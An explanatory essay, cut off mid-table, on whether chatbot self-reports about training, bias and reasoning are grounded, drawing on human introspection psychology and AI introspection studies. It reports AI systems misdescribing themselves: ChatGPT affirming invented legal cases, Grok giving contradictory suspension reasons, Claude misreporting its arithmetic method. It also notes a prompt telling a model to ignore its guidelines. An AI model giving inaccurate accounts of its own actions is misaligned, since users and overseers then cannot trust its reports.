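# Why users trust language model explanations of their own training and biases

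## What happens when a user asks a language model about itself

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on these models, and people ask the chatbots about nearly everything, including the chatbots themselves. A self-report is any statement a model produces about itself, including its training, identity, behaviour, biases, memory or inner workings. Self-reports are written in fluent first-person prose, and users often treat them as first-hand accounts. Some are true, but others are confabulations, which are sincere-sounding explanations that a model produces without access to the real cause and without intent to deceive.

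Suppose a user asks a chatbot "What were you trained on?", "Are you biased?" and "Will you learn from this chat?" The chatbot answers all three confidently within seconds. The first question is about a collection of documents that a developer put together months earlier. The second is about a pattern that would show up only across many answers to many people. The third is largely about what a company does with its records after the conversation ends. The model's input contains none of this information unless someone has added a description of it.

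### From training to a first-person answer

Developers make such a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a network of adjustable numbers called weights learns to predict the next token (a word-sized piece of text) in a very large amount of text from web pages, books and computer code. This process changes the weights a little at a time and leaves no catalogue of documents for the finished model to consult. The documents also do not usually come with a label identifying them as training data. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a base model may well continue a question with another question, because questions often follow one another in ordinary writing.

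Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers first train it on example dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and then usually on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This takes far less text than pretraining. For OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions and the training data, Šekrst counts about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues against four trillion tokens of pretraining. The people who compare answers can prefer a polite or plausible self-description to a clumsy one, but they cannot reward a description for matching the network's internal states because they see only the text.

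Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining and post-training in terms of characters. Predicting what a politician, a forum poster or a fictional robot will write next requires some model of what each is like, so a language model learns many characters in pretraining. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, the "I" in an answer refers to the Assistant, and a statement can fit that character without being true of the underlying network.

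The model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. The model works from its context window, which is the text it can read while producing an answer. This includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and often instructions that the user never sees. The model uses this text to compute long lists of numbers, called activations, and derives the next token from them.

### Five sources for an answer

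Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including news stories, research papers, product announcements and science fiction. A model can learn accurate general facts from it, such as that language models learn from web text and that researchers have found social biases in many of them. But developers collect this text before the new model exists, so at best it describes the model's predecessors and competitors. A chatbot can even give the name of a rival's product as its own. Base models do learn the idea of a talking machine. Šekrst found that when the OLMo 2 base model wrote in the first person as an AI, 74 percent of the cases came from prompts asking it to continue a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was a bare question, it wrote as an AI in 0.8 percent of its continuations.

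Models also learn first-person descriptions of thoughts and feelings from human writing, and these descriptions may have no connection to the model that reproduces them (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Marks and colleagues give two examples from Claude models. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. It listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing.

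Text about AI can also change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' scores for misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent, and the effects weakened but persisted after post-training. A model's description of itself and the behaviour it describes could therefore come from the same documents. The description would then be true even though the model had not examined anything to produce it.

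The self-descriptions that developers teach in post-training are a more direct source. They can teach a model to correctly state its name, its maker and that it is an AI. They also explain much of the stock phrasing. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in four bodies of training text. It never appears in the Pile, an older pretraining collection of about 383 billion tokens. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues for post-training. "I don't have personal opinions", a natural opening for an answer to "Are you biased?", appears 0.04 times per billion tokens in Dolma and about 224 times per billion in the dialogues.

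A taught sentence of this kind is generic, because its writers composed it before anyone had measured the finished model's biases, and the model repeats it whatever those biases are. Different companies also teach different sentences. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, an online essay, compares answers to the question "Do you think you are conscious?" Claude Opus 4.5 professed uncertainty, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that they did not think so. The essay also quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company traced such professions of uncertainty to training data, using a method that estimates which documents most influenced an output. The search often led to material about the model's character, specifically about uncertainty over its consciousness. Training therefore helped shape Claude's answer, as it presumably did the other models'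 denials.

A model's hidden instructions can be much more current than its training data. Anthropic starts every conversation in its Claude apps with instructions called a system prompt, and *Anthropic's Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-titled page with the instructions in English, reproduces several versions. The version of 9 November 2026 gives the model's name, lists the company's other models and gives May 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. It also describes how Anthropic suspended and then restored access to two models in June and July, and adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", so an accurate answer about those weeks comes from the prompt.

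The notes in a model's system prompt go out of date and leave things out. The version of 30 October names Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models, while the version ten days later names Fable 5.2. Neither lists the training data. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the updates do not apply to the Claude API, the service through which other companies build products on the same models, so a shop's chatbot running on Claude may have no such note. Anthropic also publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Users therefore cannot always find out which instructions shaped an answer.

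A chatbot with a search tool can also retrieve documents, which are the best available source for some questions. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff date for each of several models, such as July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, but these dates don't show what the data contains. When a user asks whether the model learns from chats, the relevant page may be about settings. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a memory feature that, as of August 2026, is on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans. An answer that is correct for one user can therefore be wrong for a colleague with another type of account, and a model can't determine which answer applies without the account details in its context window.

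A model can use the conversation so far to correctly describe what the user wrote earlier and features of its own replies, and to infer other facts about itself. One such fact is its sampling temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model that controls how random its choice of words is. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. When they added that it was a language model and so did have a temperature, it correctly judged from its consistent and unadventurous replies that the setting was "relatively low".

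But the user's own prompt can also make a model's report about itself misleading. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeats the temperature test with more prompts and settings. After a request for a "crazy sentence", models often reported a high temperature even when it was low. They apparently based their reports on how wild the sentence looked, even though the user had asked for a wild one. The same can happen with bias. A user who types "Admit it, you're biased against conservatives" adds a strong hint to the context window, and the reply may reflect that hint more than any tendency of the model.

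A model's activations are the only place it could find information about itself that an outsider with the same text and records would lack. Researchers call this privileged access. Activations might, for example, reflect the fact that a name in a job application had tilted an assessment of the applicant, even if nothing in the written assessment showed it. They are much less likely to contain the list of training documents, and a company's data policy is not a state of the network. Even when the activations hold relevant information, the model may not use it to explain its answer. A state can affect an answer while the explanation comes entirely from learned phrases, and ordinary training does little to reward explanations for matching the state. Some models can sometimes name a concept that experimenters have planted in their activations, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language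 Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that failures "remain the norm".

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "I am a transformer". A transformer is the network design behind most current language models, so this is very probably true. Lindsey uses nearly the same example to distinguish accurate self-reports from grounded ones. An accurate report matches the facts, whatever produced it. A grounded report is caused by the state or process it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report. A model can correctly call itself a transformer because its developers taught it the phrase, without inspecting its own architecture. If engineers built the next model on another design but trained it on the same example dialogues, it would still falsely call itself a transformer.

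Šekrst compares a model's statements about itself to a recording. A person who says that it is raining gives a listener a reason to believe it, because the rain is part of why the person spoke. A tape of the same words carries no information about today's weather, however sincere the original speaker was. Similarly, if a chatbot has learned to deny having opinions, the denial is weak evidence that it has no leanings, and a learned confession of bias would be equally weak evidence that it has some. People also learn their words for pain from others, though, and Šekrst accepts that a complete history of a phrase leaves open whether some inner state also contributes to its use. For the models in that study, there is no independent evidence that the reports change when the states do.

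An ungrounded report can still be useful. If a user asks for a model's cutoff date, an answer taken from a correct note in the system prompt is as useful as a grounded one. Grounding matters most for questions whose answers nobody could have written down beforehand, such as "Why did you rank this applicant second?"

Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require an accurate report that is causally linked to the internal state. They count a model's correct estimate of its own sampling temperature as a minimal case, even though the link runs through text the model had already written. Lindsey would exclude that case because his definition requires the link to stay inside the network. It also requires some internal recognition of the state before the model puts it into words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* requires privileged access,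 and the temperature reports failed that test because models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. The looser definition seems adequate for describing how an answer came about, but the stricter ones better suit a user who wants to learn something that a careful reader of the transcript could not work out.

### Why a second question can bring a second explanation

A user who doubts an answer will often ask again in other words. This is a sensible check on a human witness, who can return to a memory of the event, but a model generates a new answer from the new text. The two answers can differ partly by chance, because the choice of each token usually involves some randomness, and partly because the new wording changes the model's activations and therefore which learned patterns influence the answer.

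Šekrst measured how much the prompt can change what a small OLMo 2 assistant says about itself. When asked "Are you conscious?" 25 times, the assistant denied being conscious 23 times and affirmed it twice. When also asked for a one-word answer with no hedging, it denied it 15 times and affirmed it nine times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it affirmed it 19 times. In a related set of questions about inner life, removing the invisible markers that indicate whose turn it is to write raised the share of affirmative answers from 8 to about 32 percent, though no user would think of this as changing the question.

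The percentages come from models with at most 1.4 billion weights answering questions about consciousness, so they can't be assumed to hold for large commercial assistants or for questions about training data. More post-training may well make answers more consistent, but consistency alone would be little evidence of accuracy, since developers can train a model to repeat a false answer as reliably as a true one.

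In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked Grok why, it gave at least three contradictory answers (Gizmodo, 2025). *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that there was no official explanation, so Grok probably had no authoritative account to retrieve. "I have no information about that" would have been more accurate than any of the answers it gave.

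### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) makes the most direct case against treating such answers as explanations. When a user asks a model how it produced an output, such as the elephant poem, the reply comes from another run of the same next-token process, with the poem now part of the text to be continued. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the poem. Sarkar argues that if the second run has no access to these, its reply cannot reflect them and is only text in the form of a justification. Asking for the poem and the explanation in a single message may well change the poem, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism.

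Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they supposedly explain. The term covers both true and false explanations. Gemini's account of the elephant poem was right about the rhyming couplets, but anyone who read the poem could have said the same.

Exoplanations do harm when people mistake them for inside knowledge. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. To check, they had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. ChatGPT said yes, and that the case could be found in legal databases. Sarkar thinks exoplanations can be useful as arguments for and against an answer that help the user judge it, and proposes that chatbots label them as such. Users can assess these arguments without knowing how the model arrived at the answer.

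The weak point in Sarkar's argument is the "if", because the further run of the model that produces an explanation is not necessarily cut off from what happened before. In a transformer, the computation for each new token can draw on internal results from earlier tokens, including those computed while the model was writing the poem. Only experiments can show whether a model uses those results when it explains itself, and whether it does so accurately. Later work tests this. Lindsey altered activations, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compares the internal processes behind a decision with those behind the report of it. Sarkar's argument is better read as a sound default than as a proof of impossibility, since a user has no reason to assume a working link exists without specific evidence of one.

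For the three questions typed at the start, much of the relevant evidence lies outside the model altogether.

| Question | Facts that would settle it | Sources that could supply them to the model |
|---|---|---|
| "What were you trained on?" | The developer's records of the data used in each training stage | Taught self-descriptions, hidden instructions or retrieved documentation, as far as the developer has disclosed the facts; pretraining text mostly covers earlier models |
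| "Are you biased?" | Comparisons of many answers to matched prompts, for a stated kind of bias | Retrieved test results for this model; pretraining text for language models in general; possibly activations, for an influence on one particular answer |
| "Will you learn from this chat?" | The provider's rules on training with user chats, the product's memory feature and the user's settings | Hidden instructions or retrieved policy pages, if they cover this product and account; the conversation, only for what the model can use within the chat |

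## How accurately people explain their own choices

A chatbot can explain an answer fluently without access to whatever produced it. People sometimes do the same, and psychologists have studied when and why for about fifty years. In a typical experiment, a researcher controls something that may affect a person's choice, asks the person to explain the choice, and checks the explanation against what actually affected it. People are bad at spotting influences that seem implausible, such as an object's position on a table. They can do much better when the influences were easy to see.

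### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known case comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In a supposed consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers tend to look at everything before they choose. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

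Embarrassment may explain some of those denials, as Nisbett and Wilson admit, but it is less likely to explain their other results. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent."

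People also credit influences that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect.

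Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. However, their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Explanations from common theories

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by remembering how they made it. People base these judgments on theories they mostly share with those around them. Someone who says "I liked the people" about a party may just have considered why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that no enemies were there. The explanation can easily be right, but an outsider could have given it too.

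To test this, Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, had women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how much each factor had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions instead, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

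The table gives the results as correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the readers rated | Readers' reports compared with actual effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
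| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, probably because everybody knows that academic credentials are supposed to affect that judgement. The observers were just as accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98, so the readers' accuracy is not evidence that their reports were grounded. Nisbett and Wilson drew a similar lesson from studies of clinicians and stockbrokers, who can describe fairly well how they weigh evidence but may only be remembering the rules they learned in training.

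These numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each correlation compares only five averages, one for each factor, and group averages can hide people who knew exactly what had influenced them. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the data in 1978 and found clear evidence that people had some access to their mental processes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected, and that agreement between participants and observers was a poor test of access. The second point seems right as far as it goes, since two people can reach the same answer in different ways.

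The meaning of the stocking answers is also disputed. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three shoppers who all say that they chose the right-hand pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia does see that pair as brighter, perhaps because of where it lies, so she gives her actual reason, though it rests on a false belief. Roberto chose it because of its position, doesn't know this, and confabulates. Swati takes "why?" as a request to justify her choice, so she offers a good reason for choosing stockings without trying to describe how she made the choice. Bortolotti thinks that most participants were like Roberto, but the experiment can't rule out the others. A user who asks a chatbot why it ranked an applicant second could likewise be asking for the cause of the ranking or for a defence of it.

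### Knowing what and knowing why

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson thought introspection had some value, though people often cite them as having shown that it is worthless. They accepted that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and that people know more than any observer about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They doubted that people know the processes that lead to these states. For example, a shopper who prefers the right-hand stockings knows that she prefers them but may be wrong about why.

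Later research supports this distinction. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (Kane, Smeekens and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which researchers interrupt people during a task to ask whether their minds had wandered. People's answers are related to their pupil size, brain activity and errors, including errors they had not noticed. Few people could produce this pattern by guessing. Kane and colleagues still warn that badly designed questions can distort the reports, especially questions about whether the wandering was deliberate, since people must then report a "why" as well as a "what".

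*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the hidden causes of that process, and then blame introspection for missing the causes. On this view, the shoppers might have known how they compared the stockings and missed only that position had influenced the comparison. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether something irrelevant has influenced a decision.

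### When the speaker cannot know the cause

Participants in the studies so far could in principle have known why they chose as they did. Research on split-brain patients rules this out. To treat these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field, and the left half usually controls speech. An experimenter can therefore show something only to the half that can't talk about it.

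Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe the most famous example in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken claw to the left half of a teenage patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which fitted the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that spoke had not seen the snow, but it could see the shovel and made up a sensible story to explain it, much as an onlooker might have.

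Gazzaniga later called the system that produces such stories the "interpreter", and argued that everyone has one. The patient's answer is probably the clearest case of confabulation in this literature, because the experimenters knew the real cause and knew that the patient had no access to it. But very few people have had this operation, and their brains were unusual even before it, so the case shows that people can explain themselves this way, not how often they do.

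### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), the Swedish researchers Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, even though the article reporting them was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research. They used a method based on a card trick to try to catch individual confabulations in ordinary people.

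In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent even when the researchers included those reported in later interviews. It made no difference whether the two faces were alike. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have noticed such a swap.

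The researchers called this choice blindness. Some people gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Independent raters scored the explanations for confidence, detail and emotion without knowing which ones followed a swap. The scores for swapped and real choices did not differ. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5 percent of those explanations.

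People in choice blindness experiments may notice more swaps than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a computer version that used photographs, in which 41 people each saw eight swaps. Participants mentioned 56 percent of the swaps at the time, but picked out 84 percent after the researchers revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs again. Ten people mentioned no swaps during the experiment, yet remembered them about as well as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they did not mention, which suggests surprise.

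This is a serious challenge, because a person who knows that the photograph is wrong and explains it anyway is playing along rather than confabulating. It probably doesn't account for everything. Some people may have worked out which pairs had changed only when they saw them all again, and a person's pupils might react to something the person hasn't consciously recognised. The computer version also gave people five seconds to look at each picture and had no magic trick to make the swap seem impossible. Detection rates vary a lot between set-ups. Participants caught 40.5 percent of 264 altered choices in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, they caught about 19 percent at once and 61 percent eventually. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel,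 Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through a wrong movement.

It is unclear how many participants in the original study sincerely believed their explanations. This may matter less to a listener than the raters' scores. Raters found participants as confident and detailed when they explained choices they had not made as when they explained their real ones.

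### Seeing bias in other people

These problems become more serious when the hidden influence is a bias. Nisbett and Wilson had students watch an interview with a teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. His appearance, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the cold version found all three irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and wrongly claimed that his appearance, accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

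In a related pattern, people recognise biases in others more readily than in themselves, which the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the "bias blind spot" in 2002. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found that more than 85 percent of a sample of over 600 Americans thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person claimed to be more biased. It is unlikely that so many of them were right, although most people can be less biased than average if a few are extremely biased. People with a smaller blind spot were not better at making decisions.

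Pronin argues that people judge whether others are biased by looking at how those people act, but judge whether they themselves are biased by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive. When they find none, they conclude that they were fair. But this search can't reveal a bias that works outside their awareness. Pronin calls this misplaced trust in looking inward the introspection illusion.

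In 2007, Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether people judge others by their behaviour only because they can't see into anyone else's mind. They recorded people saying whatever came to mind while considering whether bias had affected their answers, and gave the recordings to observers. The speakers mostly persuaded themselves that they were not biased, but the recordings did not sway the observers.

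If people treated chatbots the way they treat one another, they would discount a chatbot's claim that it had looked for bias in itself and found none. The introspection illusion alone therefore can't explain why users believe such claims. It does suggest that a better way to check for bias is to compare many decisions and ignore the decision-maker's introspective reports.

### When people do know what mattered to them

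The strongest recent evidence in favour of introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, the participants rated how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights they had worked out from the choices alone.

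The simplest way to work out the weights assumes that people add up the attributes:

value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each *x* is the home's score on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. If sizes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, a home of 2,000 square feet scores 0.5. Each *w* is the weight the person gives to that attribute. The model predicts that the person will tend to choose the home with the higher total.

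Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen. A person who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 values A at about 0.70 and B at 0.48, and should choose A. Someone with the two weights reversed values A at about 0.26 and B at 0.76, and should choose B. One choice reveals little about a person's weights, but a computer can search for the weights that best fit 100 choices.

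Many people take shortcuts, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models in which a person used only one attribute, counted several attributes equally, or noted only which home was better on each attribute. Full weighing of all the attributes described only about 40 percent of participants. Older studies had assumed that everyone chose this way, so they may have underestimated people's self-knowledge. The researchers tested their method on simulated choosers whose weights they already knew, and it recovered those weights.

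In the two studies of homes, the weights people said they gave each attribute and the weights fitted to their choices had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86. In the study of films, the average was 0.57. Some of this accuracy was easy, since about half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without people who used a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants described their shortcuts less accurately. Between 35 and 47 percent got all of them right, compared with about 17 percent by chance.

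The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 people who work in decision science, and their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

Participants might have done this well just by remembering their choices and working backwards. To test this, the researchers showed each person in a new group all the choices one original participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they estimated that participant's weights. These observers did fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, but the original participants did better, at 0.80 and 0.57. The original participants therefore knew something that a motivated outsider could not infer from their choices alone.

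That extra knowledge may have come from what people already knew about themselves, for example that they hate small homes, rather than from introspection. Morris and colleagues accept that this could be the full explanation but think it unlikely, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging.

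The finding may not hold in other settings, because the attributes were in a table in front of the participants, the stakes were low, and participants had been told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The questions covered the nine attributes and the shortcuts, so the study did not test whether people would have noticed an influence like the position of the stockings. It also did not test social biases, which people may prefer not to see or admit. Its results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's if people are good at reporting the considerations they weighed deliberately but bad at reporting influences they did not notice. Participants' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective they felt did not predict it.

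### Comparing a self-report with an outsider's guess

Both sides of this debate rely on the same test. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could guess from a general description of the situation. If a person says that good grades made an applicant seem intelligent, and any stranger would have guessed the same, the listener has learned nothing new about how that person decided.

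How well people explain their own choices compared with outside observers depends heavily on what the observers know. Those in the job-applicant study had only one-line descriptions, while those in the study by Morris and colleagues saw every choice and had a financial reason to study them. Doing better than the second group is much more impressive. For a language model, a suitable observer might be a different model that reads the same prompt and answer, or a person with a record of how the model has answered similar questions. If the model's own explanation is no better than theirs, a user might as well ask them instead.

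The test can mislead in both directions. A person may beat the outsider because of private memories rather than insight into the decision. A report that does come from the decision process may only tie with the outsider's if the answer was easy to guess. The test is best at measuring how much a self-report adds to what a listener could already find out, and researchers need other methods to show where the report came from.

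The human findings should not be applied directly to language models, and error rates from shoppers or students don't measure how often a chatbot's explanations are wrong. But models could easily make the same kind of mistake, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people's theories about why people do things. Models are also taught descriptions of themselves, which makes them a little like Nisbett and Wilson's stockbrokers reciting the rules of their profession.

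Evidence that people can report accurately on themselves is also hard to apply to language models. Decades of checks against behaviour and physiology give some reason to trust people's reports of what they feel or attend to, but those checks don't support a model's reports just because it uses the same words. People's knowledge of which attributes mattered when they chose a home also doesn't show that a model has similar knowledge of its own choices.

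Language models are easier to experiment on than people. Nisbett and Wilson could not show the same person the same applicant twice, with and without the spilled coffee, so they compared groups. A researcher can give a model both versions thousands of times, and can also inspect or alter its activations. Researchers have already adapted the decision-weight task for language models, so they can test directly whether a model can report its own decision weights instead of relying on an analogy with people.

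## Tests of whether models can report their own internal states

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. It found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the approximate total, and the other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

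The model presumably developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict text containing sums, and learned to explain addition from people's explanations. Nothing in its training forced its explanations to match its method. Lindsey lists wrong accounts of calculation among the common failures of self-reports.

A model that explains itself incorrectly once may still do so correctly at other times. To test whether it can, researchers need to know the real internal cause, keep it out of the text the model can read, and rule out a good guess. They have tried several such tests since 2024. Some reports have passed, though only in narrow settings, and researchers disagree about what passing means.

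### Predicting one's own answers

A model with privileged access to its own internal states should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests this. In one example, a model completes the sentence "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model what the second character of its answer to that prompt would be. The correct reply is "i", and the model has to give it without writing out any reasoning.

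Before any special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Llama still predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions about itself changed too.

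This is evidence of a limited kind of privileged access. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then read off the second letter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this gives the model information an outsider lacks, but point out that the model doesn't need to represent how it produces the answer. Similarly, a person can imagine reading a menu and say what they would order without knowing why they like it. The ability also failed when the prediction depended on a long output, such as a story, and did not carry over to related tasks.

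*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) raised a different problem. If two models give nearly the same probability to every next word, each should predict the other almost as well as it predicts itself. A model therefore proves little by predicting itself better than a very different model can. Song and colleagues controlled for this similarity in tests that used questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. According to Atkinson and colleagues, similarity largely explained models' apparent advantage in reporting on themselves.

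These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Song and colleagues looked for introspection in models without special training, while Binder and colleagues found it mostly after such training. A user's ordinary chatbot may therefore be little better than a closely related model at describing its own behaviour, even if training could teach it to predict some of its short answers.

Singh and colleagues also found a simpler flaw in another kind of test, in which success did not require a model to read its own activations. Researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new ones. A simple classifier that saw only the input words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy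 fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

### Trained preferences that nobody described to the model

Another approach is to give a model a new trait and see whether the model can describe it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues made models risk-seeking or risk-averse by fine-tuning them (training them further on a narrow set of examples). The examples showed the behaviour without naming it. When asked about themselves in a new conversation, the models described the trait with some accuracy. A model trained to write insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

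No one had taught the models these sentences, so they were not just reciting them. But Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that training on risky choices might also have trained the models to describe themselves as risk-seeking. If fine-tuning makes the whole Assistant character more reckless, it could change both the models' choices and their self-descriptions, so the descriptions would be accurate without depending on the choices.

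Plunkett and colleagues wanted a trait that was much harder to guess, so they adapted the task in which people had reported fairly accurately how they weighed the features of homes. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make and randomly assigned weights for five attributes. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, leaving the weights out of the training data.

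For example, a model might choose a hotel for Prometheus. The two hotels below come from a prompt printed by Atkinson and colleagues, who used the same design, but the ranges and weights are invented. The calculation scales each attribute by its range, as it did for the homes.

| Attribute | Hotel A | Hotel B | Width of range | (A − B) ÷ range | Prometheus's weight | Contribution |
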